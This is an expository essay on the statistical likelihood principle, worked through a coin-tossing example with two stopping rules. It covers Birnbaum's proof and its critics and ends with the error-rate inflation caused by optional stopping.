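# The likelihood principle and reliable inference: whether statistical evidence can ignore the stopping rule and still control error

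## What does the likelihood principle say, and what does reliability require?

According to the likelihood principle (LP), everything that a set of observations reveals about an unknown quantity is contained in the likelihood function, which records how probable each candidate value of that quantity would have made those observations. Outcomes that could have occurred but did not are therefore irrelevant to the conclusion. Statisticians have argued over the principle under this name since 1962. Bayesians, who express uncertainty about unknown quantities as probabilities, generally accept it. Frequentists generally reject it because they judge a method by how often it would go wrong in repeated use, and that frequency depends on outcomes that might have occurred. The dispute matters in practice because it affects whether the reader of a finished experiment needs to know why data collection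 stopped when it did.

### One record of tosses, two plans

Suppose a coin lands heads 9 times and tails 3 times, with a tail on the last toss. Let θ be its probability of heads, which is the same on every toss and unaffected by earlier tosses. Two experimenters could have obtained this record using different stopping rules. One decided beforehand to toss the coin 12 times. The other decided to toss it until the third tail, which came on toss 12.

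Each plan has its own sampling model: the probabilities that each possible value of θ gives to every outcome the experiment could have had. Under the first plan the outcome is a number of heads between 0 and 12. Any particular sequence with 9 heads and 3 tails has probability θ⁹(1−θ)³, and 220 sequences fit that description, so

P(9 heads in 12 tosses) = 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³.

Under the second plan the outcome is the number of tosses needed, which can be 3, 4, 5 and so on without limit. The last toss has to be a tail. That leaves two tails to place among the first 11 tosses, which can happen in 55 ways:

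P(third tail on toss 12) = 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³.

Statisticians call the first model binomial and the second negative binomial. Each formula becomes a likelihood function when the data are held fixed and θ varies. Only comparisons between values of θ matter, so a constant factor can be ignored. The first function is four times the second at every θ, so the two are proportional and both peak at θ = 3/4. Dividing either function by its peak gives the relative likelihood, which for a fair coin (θ = 1/2) is 4096/19683, or about 0.21.

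The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true, which is easily confused with the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (Mayo, 2018) gives the example of a promotional letter that lists only stocks that went up. If the firm's method always picks winners, the letter is certain to list only winners. That hypothesis therefore has a likelihood of 1, but that doesn't make the hypothesis probable.

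Now take the hypothesis that the coin is fair, with the suspicion that it favours heads. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of an outcome at least as extreme as the one observed. For the experimenter who planned 12 tosses, the outcomes at least as extreme are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 299/4096 = 0.073.

For the experimenter who waited for the third tail, they are all the cases in which the wait lasted 12 tosses or longer. That happens exactly when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails:

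(55 + 11 + 1) / 2048 = 67/2048 = 0.033.

The second figure is smaller because 12 tosses is unusually many for a fair coin, which shows its third tail after six on average. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the second experimenter rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair and the first does not. Goldstein, in *Statistical inference*, works through the mirror image of this case, with three successes in twelve trials. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) treats the same comparison as the classic illustration of the LP.

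Rejecting a true hypothesis is a Type I error, and the threshold of 0.05 keeps its probability to at most 5%. A confidence interval contains every value of θ that the test would not reject. Its coverage is the probability, before the data are collected, that the interval will contain the true value. For the coin, the one-sided 95% interval runs from 0.473 upwards under the 12-toss plan and from 0.530 upwards under the third-tail plan. The interval therefore includes the fair coin's value of 0.5 only under the 12-toss plan, even though the twelve tosses are the same.

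A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses opinion before the data are seen. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood function and rescaling to total 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after the data. With a prior that spreads probability evenly over all values of θ, the posterior density is 2860 θ⁹(1−θ)³, and the posterior probability that θ is 1/2 or less is 0.046. The plan doesn't affect the posterior, because the factor of 220 or 55 cancels in the rescaling. The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, averaging the likelihood over a prior where a hypothesis covers many values of θ. Multiplying the prior odds between the hypotheses by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, as *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains. The Bayes factor for an unknown bias, with all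 values equally probable beforehand, against an exactly fair coin is 4096/2860, about 1.4, under either plan. However, some default priors, such as the Jeffreys prior, depend on the sampling model, and *Theory of Inference* (Rougier, 2017) points out that methods using them violate the LP.

### The principle stated exactly

Take two experiments with the same unknown parameter θ. Let x be an outcome of the first and y an outcome of the second, and suppose that

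f₁(x; θ) = c · f₂(y; θ) for every θ,

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities under the two sampling models and c is a positive number that does not involve θ. Then, according to the LP, x and y support the same conclusions about θ. In the coin example c is 4.

P-values and confidence intervals fail this condition, and Rougier argues that the failure is general. If we redistribute probability among the outcomes that did not occur, while keeping the probability of the observed outcome fixed for every θ, the likelihood function stays the same. Any method whose answer changes therefore violates the LP, and this can happen to every method that bases its answer on the frequency of error over possible outcomes.

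The LP rules out any method that treats x and y differently, but it leaves open what to conclude from either. A single reported interval doesn't show whether its author followed the LP, because a Bayesian and a frequentist may well report the same interval using different procedures.

Both sides sometimes forget that the LP has a limited scope. It applies only while everyone accepts the sampling model as correct. If all nine heads had come before the three tails, a sensible reader would wonder whether θ had stayed constant, but a likelihood function that assumes a constant θ is the same for every ordering. Goldstein therefore leaves tests of the model's fit outside the principle. The LP also does not cover planning. Before the first toss there is no observed likelihood function, and someone choosing between 12 and 100 tosses has to consider what might happen. By Mayo's account, even Richard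 Royall, a leading advocate of likelihoods as the measure of evidence, allows error probabilities a role in planning.

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, attacks the LP's condition that the two experiments share a parameter. On his account, a likelihood function assigns numbers to probability distributions, and θ only labels those distributions, as inches label lengths. The binomial and negative binomial families contain different distributions, so their likelihood functions have different domains and cannot be proportional. He compares the LP to a law under which fifty Canadian dollars and fifty US dollars must have the same effect on a bank account.

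Vos also makes a numerical argument, which can be applied to the coin. At θ = 1/2 the slope of the log-likelihood is 12 under both plans. Vos holds that slopes from different families can be compared only after each is divided by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the Fisher information. For a fair coin the Fisher information is 48 under the plan of 12 tosses and 24 under the plan that stops at the third tail, so the standardized slopes are 1.73 and 2.45. The arithmetic is right, but I doubt that it would persuade a defender of the LP, because a standard deviation is an average over outcomes that did not occur.

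The currency analogy also fits the coin badly, because θ is the same tendency of the same coin whichever plan the experimenter follows. Vos proposes to rename the thesis the "parameter principle" because its supporters and opponents disagree about whether a shared parameter settles the matter, and in doing so he in effect concedes that this is the point in dispute.

### Three claims close to the LP

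The sufficiency principle is much weaker than the LP. It requires the same conclusion from any two outcomes of one experiment that share the value of a sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if, once its value is known, the distribution of the remaining details of the data does not depend on the parameter. With 12 planned tosses, the number of heads is sufficient. Given 9 heads, for example, all 220 orderings are equally probable whatever θ is. Frequentists widely accept the sufficiency principle, and the p-value of 0.073 satisfies it because it depends on the number of heads and not on their order. The LP goes further because it also applies to outcomes of different experiments.

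The LP implies the stopping rule principle. A stopping rule determines when data collection ends, possibly in light of the data so far. Under the principle, a rule that depends only on the observed data does not affect the evidence those data provide. Goldstein and Rougier both give the proof. After each toss, the rule sets a probability of continuing, given the record so far. The probability of the whole record is the product of these probabilities, the probability of stopping at the end, and θ⁹(1−θ)³. Only the last factor contains θ, so all such rules yield proportional likelihood functions. The argument fails if a friend who knows the coin's bias decides when to stop, because the moment of stopping then carries information about θ.

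The LP also applies when nobody chose when to stop. Rougier gives the standard example of a laboratory with two instruments, the more accurate of which is free only 20% of the time. Which instrument a scientist uses is an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on the parameter. Its probability, 0.2 or 0.8, enters the likelihood function only as a constant factor, so it does not affect the conclusion under the LP. The conclusion depends on the instrument actually used, not on the other one. Many frequentists reach the same conclusion by calculating error rates separately for each instrument.

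The law of likelihood is a different and stronger commitment than the LP. The philosopher Ian Hacking formulated it in 1965. It holds that data favour one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. For the coin, the data favour θ = 3/4 over θ = 1/2 by a ratio of 4.8. The LP requires only that this comparison come out the same under both plans, while the law treats 4.8 as a measure of the strength of the evidence. Mayo notes that the LP does not entail the law, and that Bayesians typically accept the LP but insist on priors, which go beyond the law.

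Hacking himself had given up the law by 1972, and one of his reasons shows how it differs from the LP. An army captures an enemy tank with serial number 2176, in a series that starts at 1. A total production of 2176 tanks then has a higher likelihood than a total of 3000, by a ratio of about 1.4. A measurement with normally distributed error can give exactly the same ratio for two hypotheses about its mean. Hacking was not inclined to say that the relative support was the same in both cases. Someone who shares his doubt can still accept the LP, because it does not compare problems with different parameters.

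### Reliability as a condition on methods

Frequentists want a guarantee that a method will seldom mislead, whatever the truth happens to be. David Cox and David Hinkley put a minimal version of this in 1974: avoid procedures that, for some possible parameter value, would mislead most of the time in hypothetical repetitions. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, gives the demand a sharper form. Let a method assign each candidate value of θ a score, with a low score meaning that the value fits the data badly. The method is valid if

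P_θ[score of θ ≤ α] ≤ α, for every θ and every α between 0 and 1.

Whatever the true value is, the method has at most an α chance of giving it a score of α or less. Walley requires this only for α up to some limit, and considers 0.1 a high enough limit, since nobody dismisses a hypothesis because it scored 0.6.

Coverage follows because the set of all values that score above α omits the true value only if that value scored α or less. The set therefore contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee extends to hypotheses that cover many values, provided that such a hypothesis never scores lower than any of its members.

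A p-value is valid by a two-line argument. Let T rank the outcomes from least to most extreme:

p(x) = P_θ[T(X) ≥ T(x)].

p(X) ≤ α only if T(X) reaches a cutoff t with P_θ[T(X) ≥ t] ≤ α; hence P_θ[p(X) ≤ α] ≤ α.

Both lines must use the same P_θ. If the probabilities in the first line come from one sampling model and the experiment followed another, the conclusion no longer holds. Suppose an experimenter plans 12 tosses, gets 9 heads, and reports 0.033, the figure for tossing until the third tail, as the score of a fair coin. More heads would give a lower score, so the score is 0.033 or less whenever 9 or more heads come up. For a fair coin tossed 12 times, that has probability 0.073, more than twice what validity allows.

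Whether validity matters for interpreting a single data set is disputed. Rougier imagines a statistician who defends confidence intervals because they control her rate of error over a career, and replies that a client should prefer someone concerned with the client's own problem. Mayo rejects this account of what error rates are for. She argues that if a method would easily have produced an impressive result without any real effect, it has tested the claim poorly in the case at hand, and that we can see this without appealing to the long run. Hers seems the stronger argument where the analyst had room to steer the result. It is less persuasive for the twelve tosses, where the analyst could have followed either plan in good faith.

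A method that obeys the LP must give the fair coin the same score under both plans. The larger p-value, 0.073, would be valid for both, but the method must also be valid under the countless other stopping rules that lead to the same likelihood function. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) describes a direct remedy, which is to give each value of θ the highest score it would receive under any stopping rule compatible with the observed relative likelihood. This satisfies the LP and keeps the error guarantee, but it may be significantly less efficient. According to the paper, that loss is justified only when the stopping rule is really unknown.

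In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the LP from premises that many frequentists accept. He came to want both the LP and reliability, but by 1969 he thought it "rather clear" that no adequate concept of evidence could meet even minimum versions of the two. Walley called that conclusion premature because, he argued, sufficiently cautious inferences can be valid whatever the probabilities of the outcomes that did not occur. It remains to ask how cautious those inferences must be, and how much anyone can still learn from them after twelve tosses of a coin.

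## Does the likelihood principle follow from premises that frequentists accept?

Birnbaum's 1962 proof derives the LP from the sufficiency principle and a principle of conditionality, according to which experiments that nobody performed are irrelevant to the conclusion. Many frequentists already relied on both principles, so the proof seemed to force them to accept the LP. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, quote the Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage, who said in the discussion of Birnbaum's paper that he came to take Bayesian statistics seriously only because he recognized the LP. The proof's logic has survived sixty years of criticism, but critics have had more success questioning whether frequentists have any reason to accept the premises in the form the proof needs.

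### Two instruments and a broken voltmeter

The case for conditionality rests largely on a two-instrument example, similar to Rougier's, in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958). A scientist measures θ with either an imprecise instrument or a precise one, chosen by a fair coin toss. Both give readings normally distributed around θ, but the imprecise instrument's standard deviation, σ₁, is far larger than the precise one's, σ₂. The scientist knows which instrument was chosen and wants to test whether θ is zero, with a 5% chance of a Type I error.

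The obvious test rejects zero when the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the instrument in use, which gives an error rate of 5% with either instrument. Cox pointed out that a different test is more powerful, meaning more likely to detect a real effect. If the effect worth detecting is about as large as σ₁, the best test is very nearly the one that rejects zero when an imprecise reading exceeds 1.28σ₁ or a precise reading exceeds 5σ₂. Its error rate is about 10% with the imprecise instrument and almost zero with the precise one, so the average is still 5%. For an effect of exactly σ₁, the chance of detection rises from about 63% to about 69%.

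Cox accepted this test for someone who wants a rule that performs well on average, but called it "surely no good" for someone who wants to learn what the data at hand show. With this test, a scientist who has an imprecise reading would treat it as stronger evidence than usual because the coin might have selected a better instrument.

Gandenberger (2015), in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, shows how hard it would be to average consistently over the chance events that determine which instrument is used. John owns a precise thermometer. His colleague is using an equally precise one after winning a coin toss, and would have had to use a poor one after losing. They get the same reading from identical samples, but if the colleague must average over the toss, only John's result is significant. If John won his thermometer in a bet ten years ago, the same reasoning requires him to average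 over the bet, and his result is no longer significant either. Hardly any scientist could list all the chance events that determined which equipment was in the laboratory.

John Pratt added a second example in his comments on Birnbaum's paper. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and all the readings are below 100. A statistician analysing them discovers that the meter only goes up to 100 volts, so it would have cut off any higher voltage. The engineer assures him that he had a second meter for high voltages and would have used it. The next day the engineer learns that the second meter was broken at the time. The statistician now wants to redo the analysis, although the readings have not changed and the engineer never needed the second meter.

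An invented example shows how the p-value can depend on whether the high-range meter works. Suppose that, under the hypothesis being tested, a tube has 80 volts with probability 0.80, 95 volts with probability 0.15 and 120 volts with probability 0.05. The engineer measures two tubes and both read 95. A high average reading counts against the hypothesis. If the high-range meter works, the outcomes at least as extreme are two readings of 95 and every pair that includes a 120, so the p-value is 0.12. If it is broken, a 120-volt tube would read 100, and the readings from a pair of 80 and 120 volts would average only 90, which is less extreme than the observed 95. That pair has probability 0.08, so the p-value drops to 0.04.

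The likelihood function is the same in both cases, because the probability of two readings of 95 does not depend on a meter for higher voltages. Berger and Wolpert therefore say the LP implies that such cut-offs are irrelevant. This result does not follow directly from conditionality. The coin in Cox's example is an ancillary statistic, but whether any tube exceeds 100 volts depends on the voltages being studied. A frequentist can therefore agree with Cox about the two instruments and with Pratt's statistician about the broken meter. Birnbaum's theorem challenges that combination of views, because it leads from Cox's case, which few people dispute, to conclusions that many frequentists reject.

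### The proof, with the coin

Birnbaum wrote Ev(E, x) for the evidential meaning of outcome x of experiment E. His principles state conditions under which two outcomes have the same evidential meaning, but he did not define the term.

Under the sufficiency principle, Ev(E, x) = Ev(E, x′) whenever a sufficient statistic has the same value for the outcomes x and x′ of E.

The weak conditionality principle concerns a mixture, in which a fair coin unconnected with θ selects one of two experiments and the experimenter then performs it. If the coin selects E₁ and the outcome is x, then

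Ev(mixture, (E₁, x)) = Ev(E₁, x),

and likewise for E₂. The strong conditionality principle extends this to every ancillary statistic, whether or not anyone tossed a coin to produce it. According to Gandenberger, Birnbaum stated the strong version in 1962, but his proof needs only the weak one.

The two plans from the coin example can now serve as the two experiments. Imagine a mixture in which a separate fair coin selects the plan. This halves the probabilities of the two results, from 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³ and 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³ to:

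P(12-toss plan, 9 heads) = 110 θ⁹(1−θ)³

P(third-tail plan, toss 12) = 27.5 θ⁹(1−θ)³.

Suppose someone learns that one of these two results occurred, but not which. The probability that it came from the 12-toss plan is 110/137.5, or 0.8, whatever θ is. Finding out which plan it was would therefore teach nothing about θ. It follows that a statistic is sufficient for the mixture if it gives these two results a common label and reports every other result in full. The rest of the proof is a chain of three equalities:

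1. Ev(12-toss plan, 9 heads) = Ev(mixture, (12-toss plan, 9 heads)), by conditionality.
2. Ev(mixture, (12-toss plan, 9 heads)) = Ev(mixture, (third-tail plan, toss 12)), by sufficiency.
3. Ev(mixture, (third-tail plan, toss 12)) = Ev(third-tail plan, toss 12), by conditionality.

The evidence is therefore the same under both plans. The only fact about the coin example that the argument uses is that the two likelihood functions are proportional. If their ratio is c instead of 4, the 0.8 becomes c/(1+c), which does not involve θ either. The same three steps therefore yield the LP for any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions. The mixture also gives an answer to Vos's objection that the two likelihood functions have different domains, because the mixture is a single family of distributions with θ as its only parameter.

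P-values must violate at least one of these steps. A frequentist who analyses the mixture as Cox recommends will report 0.073 if the 12-toss plan ran and 0.033 if the third-tail plan ran. The two results share the value of a sufficient statistic, so reporting different p-values for them violates step 2. A frequentist who averages over the mixture will report 0.053 for both results. This satisfies step 2 but violates steps 1 and 3, because someone who simply planned 12 tosses would report 0.073, not 0.053.

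### Restricting the premises

In 1970, James Durbin proposed allowing conditioning only on ancillary statistics that can be computed from the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the sufficient statistic that compresses the data the most. In the coin mixture, the minimal sufficient statistic has the same value for both results, so the plan that ran cannot be computed from it. Durbin's rule therefore forbids conditioning on the plan, and steps 1 and 3 fail.

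Savage objected that under such a rule a tiny change in an experiment could lead to a very different conclusion. In the coin mixture, for example, Durbin's rule gives the average p-value, 0.053. But suppose that once in a billion times the assistant writes "12" when the third tail really came on toss 13. The two likelihood functions are then no longer exactly proportional, so the minimal sufficient statistic separates the two results and Durbin's rule again allows conditioning on the plan. If the third-tail plan ran, the mere possibility of this error lowers the p-value from 0.053 to 0.033.

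In 1975 Jack Kalbfleisch restricted the other premise, the sufficiency principle. He distinguished experimental ancillaries, which come from an actual random choice such as Cox's coin toss, from mathematical ancillaries, whose distribution merely happens not to depend on θ. In his scheme the sufficiency principle applies only to experiments without such a random choice. The statistician conditions on the plan that was run before looking for a sufficient statistic, so step 2 never takes place and the p-values stay at 0.073 and 0.033.

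This fits the practice of a frequentist who follows Cox, but it depends on a distinction that is not in the sampling model. Two experiments can give every outcome the same probability for every θ even if only one of them begins with a coin toss. Gandenberger doubts that anyone can define this distinction precisely. He also argues that any other restriction that blocks Birnbaum's proof would have to be stronger than Durbin's and Kalbfleisch's or rely on accidental features of the two experiments.

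Gandenberger's own proof replaces the sufficiency principle with a premise about experiments that have only one stage. If an experimenter has a spinner on which some group of regions is known to fill a fraction p of the area, she could spin it once, or she could first toss a coin with probability p of heads. After heads, she would use a spinner showing only that group, and after tails, one showing only the remaining regions, in their original proportions. Every result has the same probability either way, and Gandenberger's premise is that it also has the same evidential meaning. He calls this the Weak Ancillary Realisability Principle, and he combines it with conditionality for mixtures of any number of experiments.

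Applied to the twelve tosses, the proof runs roughly as follows. Let L be 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³, the probability of 9 heads under the 12-toss plan. Thirteen regions, one for each possible number of heads, fill half of a spinner with total area 1. Each region's size is proportional to the probability of its result under the 12-toss plan, so the 9-heads region has area L/2. A blank region has area (1−L)/2, and other regions fill the remaining L/2. The 9-heads region then belongs to two groups that each fill half the spinner: the thirteen regions for numbers of heads, and the pair made up of the 9-heads region and the blank region.

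- If the experimenter splits off the thirteen results, the single spin becomes a coin toss that may lead to the 12-toss plan.
- If she splits off the pair, it becomes a coin toss that may lead to a bare yes-or-no experiment, in which "yes" has probability L.

Under the conditionality principle, the coin toss that selected the experiment is irrelevant in both cases, so nine heads in 12 tosses has the same evidential meaning as a "yes". Replacing the coin with a spinner of different proportions links the plan to stop at the third tail to the same yes-or-no experiment. Nine heads under that plan therefore also has the same evidential meaning as a "yes", and the likelihood principle follows.

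Kalbfleisch's restriction does not block this proof, because Gandenberger applies the new premise only to one-stage experiments. To avoid Durbin's restriction as well, he divides the leftover area so that no region in it has a likelihood function proportional to that of 9 heads. His division fails for the coin if θ can take any value from 0 to 1, because it relies on the smallest value of L, which is then zero. A division that varies with θ in some other way fixes this minor fault.

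Given the proof, Kalbfleisch's followers can reply only that an actual coin toss affects the evidence even when it changes no probability. This reply is consistent, but it is hard to see what the effect could be in the spinner case.

### Mayo's objection and the replies

The philosopher Deborah Mayo leaves the premises unrestricted and denies that the LP follows from them. In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014), she reads weak conditionality as an instruction to assess the result by the sampling distribution of the experiment that produced the data, once we know which one it was, and not by the mixture's distribution.

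On this reading, sufficiency shows that the two coin results count as the same evidence when the statistician averages over the mixture, which gives both a p-value of 0.053. Conditionality rules out that averaging and requires a p-value of 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan. Neither principle makes the results equivalent once the p-values are calculated separately, so a frequentist can accept both and still reject the LP. Mayo concludes that Birnbaum's argument either gives contradictory instructions for the same data or assumes from the start that sampling distributions don't matter.

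She can cite Birnbaum in support. In 1975 he said that adopting "an unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality" had led him to what he called the monster of the likelihood axiom. He contrasted that formulation with the one-sided form that statisticians had applied.

Mayo's critics answer that the theorem still uses the equivalence formulation as its premise. In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, Dawid (2014) argues that Mayo's refutation fails because her conditionality principle is not Birnbaum's. Birnbaum's version states that the result has the same evidential meaning with the coin toss as without it, which is an equivalence and not an instruction to condition. Gandenberger makes the same distinction and adds that instructions can contradict each other but equivalences of this kind cannot. A Bayesian satisfies both of Birnbaum's principles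 without choosing between the mixture and the experiment that ran, because the posterior is the same either way.

Mayo also objects that Birnbaum's sufficient statistic reports a result from an experiment that nobody performed. In the version she examines, the two results share a label, which is the outcome of one of them, so someone who tossed until the third tail would report 9 heads in 12 planned tosses. Bjørnstad (2014) points out in reply that any unused label would do. For our coin, it could be the proportion of heads, 9/12, which anyone can compute from either record without referring to the other plan. Mayo's doubt about whether anyone could perform the mixture also seems misplaced. No coin toss can guarantee one of the two matching results, but the proof requires only that they be possible, and anyone with a second coin could run this mixture in a few minutes.

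Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, locate the disagreement most precisely by separating a method's output from the inference a person finally draws. Mayo's conditionality principle concerns the final inference, while her sufficiency principle concerns only the method's output when applied to the mixture. The frequentist who reports 0.073 or 0.033 satisfies both, because the mixture p-value would have been 0.053 for either result and she never uses it. Peña and Berger agree that these two principles do not imply the LP. If both principles concern the final inference, as Birnbaum's do, his proof is valid.

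The critics are right about the theorem, but Mayo's position is consistent, and many frequentists probably hold it. Under this position, two results that share a sufficient statistic lead to different final inferences. This violates the sufficiency principle, the premise that Kalbfleisch openly gave up. Frequentists may never have accepted that principle for mixtures, having become used to it in single experiments such as the 12 planned tosses.

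### Chains of conditioning

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, finds the weakness in the conditionality principle itself. He treats each principle as a relation between pairs, each consisting of an experiment and its observed outcome. Two pairs are related by conditionality if conditioning on some ancillary statistic turns one into the other. Evans uses the strong version of the principle, which allows any ancillary statistic.

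This relation is not transitive. A can be related to B, and B to C, without A being related to C. Sharing a factor greater than 1 is another such relation. The numbers 2 and 6 share a factor, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. Making that relation transitive would relate every whole number above 1 to every other, because any two of them share factors with their product.

Conditionality fails to be transitive because an experiment can have rival ancillaries. In Evans's example θ is either 1 or 2, and an observation consists of two digits, each of which is 1 or 2:

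| Observation | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

The first digit is 1 with probability 1/3 whatever θ is, and the second digit is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever θ is. Each digit is therefore ancillary on its own, although the two together are informative. If the observation is (1,1), θ = 1 has the higher likelihood. Given that the first digit is 1, the method of choosing the value with the higher likelihood is correct with probability 1/2 if θ is 1 and 3/4 if θ is 2. Given that the second digit is 1, these probabilities are 1/3 and 5/6. A frequentist has no evident reason to prefer one pair of probabilities to the other, and conditioning on both digits leaves only the observed outcome. The likelihood ratio for (1,1) is 2 whether one conditions on the first digit,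 the second or neither.

Anyone who accepts each conditioning step as an equality of evidence must also equate the two conditional experiments, since both are equated with the original. Evans proves that adding all the equalities such chains produce gives exactly the LP, without using sufficiency. In his view, Birnbaum's theorem tacitly assumes that we accept the added equalities, and frequentists have no good reason to do so. Evans (2014), also replying to Mayo, accepts her reasoning but holds that the fault lies in conditionality, not in its combination with sufficiency. He is not a frequentist, and thinks that a prior distribution removes the difficulty.

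Peña and Berger give two answers. First, Birnbaum wrote Ev as a function that assigns one evidential meaning to each pair. If A and B have the same value, and B and C do too, then A and C must have the same value, without any further assumption. Second, Evans's example concerns only strong conditionality. Neither digit records a coin toss that selected an experiment, so weak conditionality does not apply to either. Someone who accepts only weak conditionality can't derive the LP from it alone, but can still derive it by adding sufficiency, as Birnbaum did.

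In September 2026, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota published *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, which defines a statistical procedure as any rule that assigns a set of outputs, such as estimates, p-values, intervals or posterior probabilities, to each experiment and outcome. A procedure respects a principle if its output is the same for any two outcomes that are equivalent under the principle. They prove that the procedures that respect conditionality are exactly those that respect the LP. Respecting sufficiency is a weaker requirement, which certain p-values meet although they violate the LP. They verified these results, along with counterparts of all ten numbered results in Evans's 2013 paper, using Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The AI model GPT-6 Astra helped them write the formal proofs.

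Their proof connects any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions by four conditioning steps. For the coin, the route passes through two artificial experiments and a yes-or-no experiment:

- Experiment A runs the 12-toss plan with probability 1/10 and otherwise produces one of two extra outcomes, u and v.
- Experiment B runs the third-tail plan with probability 4/10 and otherwise produces one of two extra outcomes of its own.
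- In the yes-or-no experiment, "yes" has probability 44 θ⁹(1−θ)³.

The probability of u in experiment A is ½ − 22 θ⁹(1−θ)³. The probability of 9 heads there is 22 θ⁹(1−θ)³, so the two together have probability exactly 1/2, whatever θ is. Experiment A therefore has rival ancillaries. Conditioning on whether the 12-toss plan ran leads back to the 12-toss plan. Conditioning on whether the outcome was one of the pair "9 heads or u" leads to the yes-or-no experiment, with 9 heads as "yes". Experiment B works in the same way. The p-values in the table are for a fair coin, tested against θ = 3/4:

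| Experiment | Outcome | Probability, as a multiple of θ⁹(1−θ)³ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-toss plan | 9 heads | 220 | 0.073 |
| Experiment A | 12-toss plan, 9 heads | 22 | 0.007 |
| Yes-or-no experiment | yes | 44 | 0.011 |
| Experiment B | third-tail plan, toss 12 | 22 | 0.013 |
| Third-tail plan | toss 12 | 55 | 0.033 |

The relative likelihood of a fair coin is 0.21 in every row, while the p-value changes at each step. A frequentist who thinks that conditioning never alters the evidence has to treat all five rows as equivalent.

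The computer-checked theorem covers only experiments with finitely many outcomes and finitely many values of θ. This matters little for the coin, because capping the third-tail plan at 1,000 tosses and limiting θ to a fine grid of values would not change the table. The breadth of the conditionality principle matters more. An experimenter could build experiment A by first choosing at random whether to run the 12-toss plan, or by first choosing at random whether to run the yes-or-no experiment, but she cannot make both choices the first stage of the same experiment. Someone who conditions only on actual random choices will therefore accept one of the two steps away from experiment A and refuse the other, unless Gandenberger's premise about the spinner persuades her that how the experiment was built is irrelevant.

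### What a frequentist can still deny

The proof requires evidential meaning to be a single thing that stays exactly equal across every step. According to Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, their theorem does not settle whether this requirement holds. If one function gives equal values to outcomes related by conditioning, the LP follows, but it is not a mathematical question whether such a function is the right way to represent what persuaded people in Cox's example.

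There is reason to doubt it. Cox argued that the analysis without the coin toss is better than the analysis with it, not that the two are equally good. Sture Holm in 1985 and Ole Barndorff-Nielsen in 1995 suggested that frequentists should likewise read the principles as an ordering, in which conditioning improves an inference. The argument then fails at experiment A. If the 12-toss plan and the yes-or-no experiment each give a better basis for inference than experiment A, nothing follows about how those two compare. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota leave a formal version of this idea to future work.

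The ordering avoids the LP, but a frequentist can't use it to choose between two ways of conditioning that both count as improvements. In Evans's example, she still has to choose between one that gives reliabilities of 1/2 and 3/4 and one that gives 1/3 and 5/6. Peña and Berger know of no restricted conditionality principle that picks out an ancillary in every problem, and the restrictions of Durbin and Kalbfleisch sometimes leave several candidates. A frequentist who conditions in some cases and not in others therefore needs to explain where she stops conditioning. The conditional error rates that Jack Kiefer and others developed are one attempt at such an explanation.

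One can also accept the theorem but deny that it decides which methods to use. The LP concerns when two outcomes are equivalent as evidence. It becomes an objection to p-values only if one adds that a method should never give different answers for equivalent evidence. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who founded the frequentist theory of testing, would not have accepted that premise, because they presented their tests as rules for action, justified by how seldom they led to error. Gandenberger, who defends the proof, also thinks this is the better reply. In his contribution to *Blogging Birnbaum's Proof* (Gandenberger and Hennig, 2013), he recommends an argument from Mayo's earlier work that anyone who follows the LP loses control of long-run error rates, which does not depend on finding a flaw in the proof. Bjørnstad, another defender, holds that the LP does not affect how methods are evaluated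 over repeated use, and that such evaluation remains important. Gandenberger notes that Birnbaum himself continued to favour frequentist methods while he was still refining his proof of the LP.

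## Should it matter why the data collection stopped?

Neither plan for the coin was chosen to favour a particular result, and their p-values of 0.073 and 0.033 are not far apart. Ignoring the stopping rule is more dangerous when a researcher checks the results as they come in and stops once they look favourable, which statisticians call optional stopping. If she is willing to continue long enough, she is certain to reject a true hypothesis. Under the LP, her final data support the same conclusion as if she had fixed the number of observations in advance.

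### Testing after every observation

Suppose observations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean μ, which is actually 0. The usual test of μ = 0 uses the standardized mean z = x̄√n, where x̄ is the average of n observations. The test rejects μ = 0 when z is 1.96 or more from zero, which happens with probability 5% for any n chosen in advance.

Now let the researcher calculate z after every observation and stop the first time it is at least 1.96 from zero. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Charles Rowe worked out in 1969 how often such a researcher would reject a true hypothesis. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these rates for normal data:

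| Maximum number of tests | Chance of rejecting a true hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

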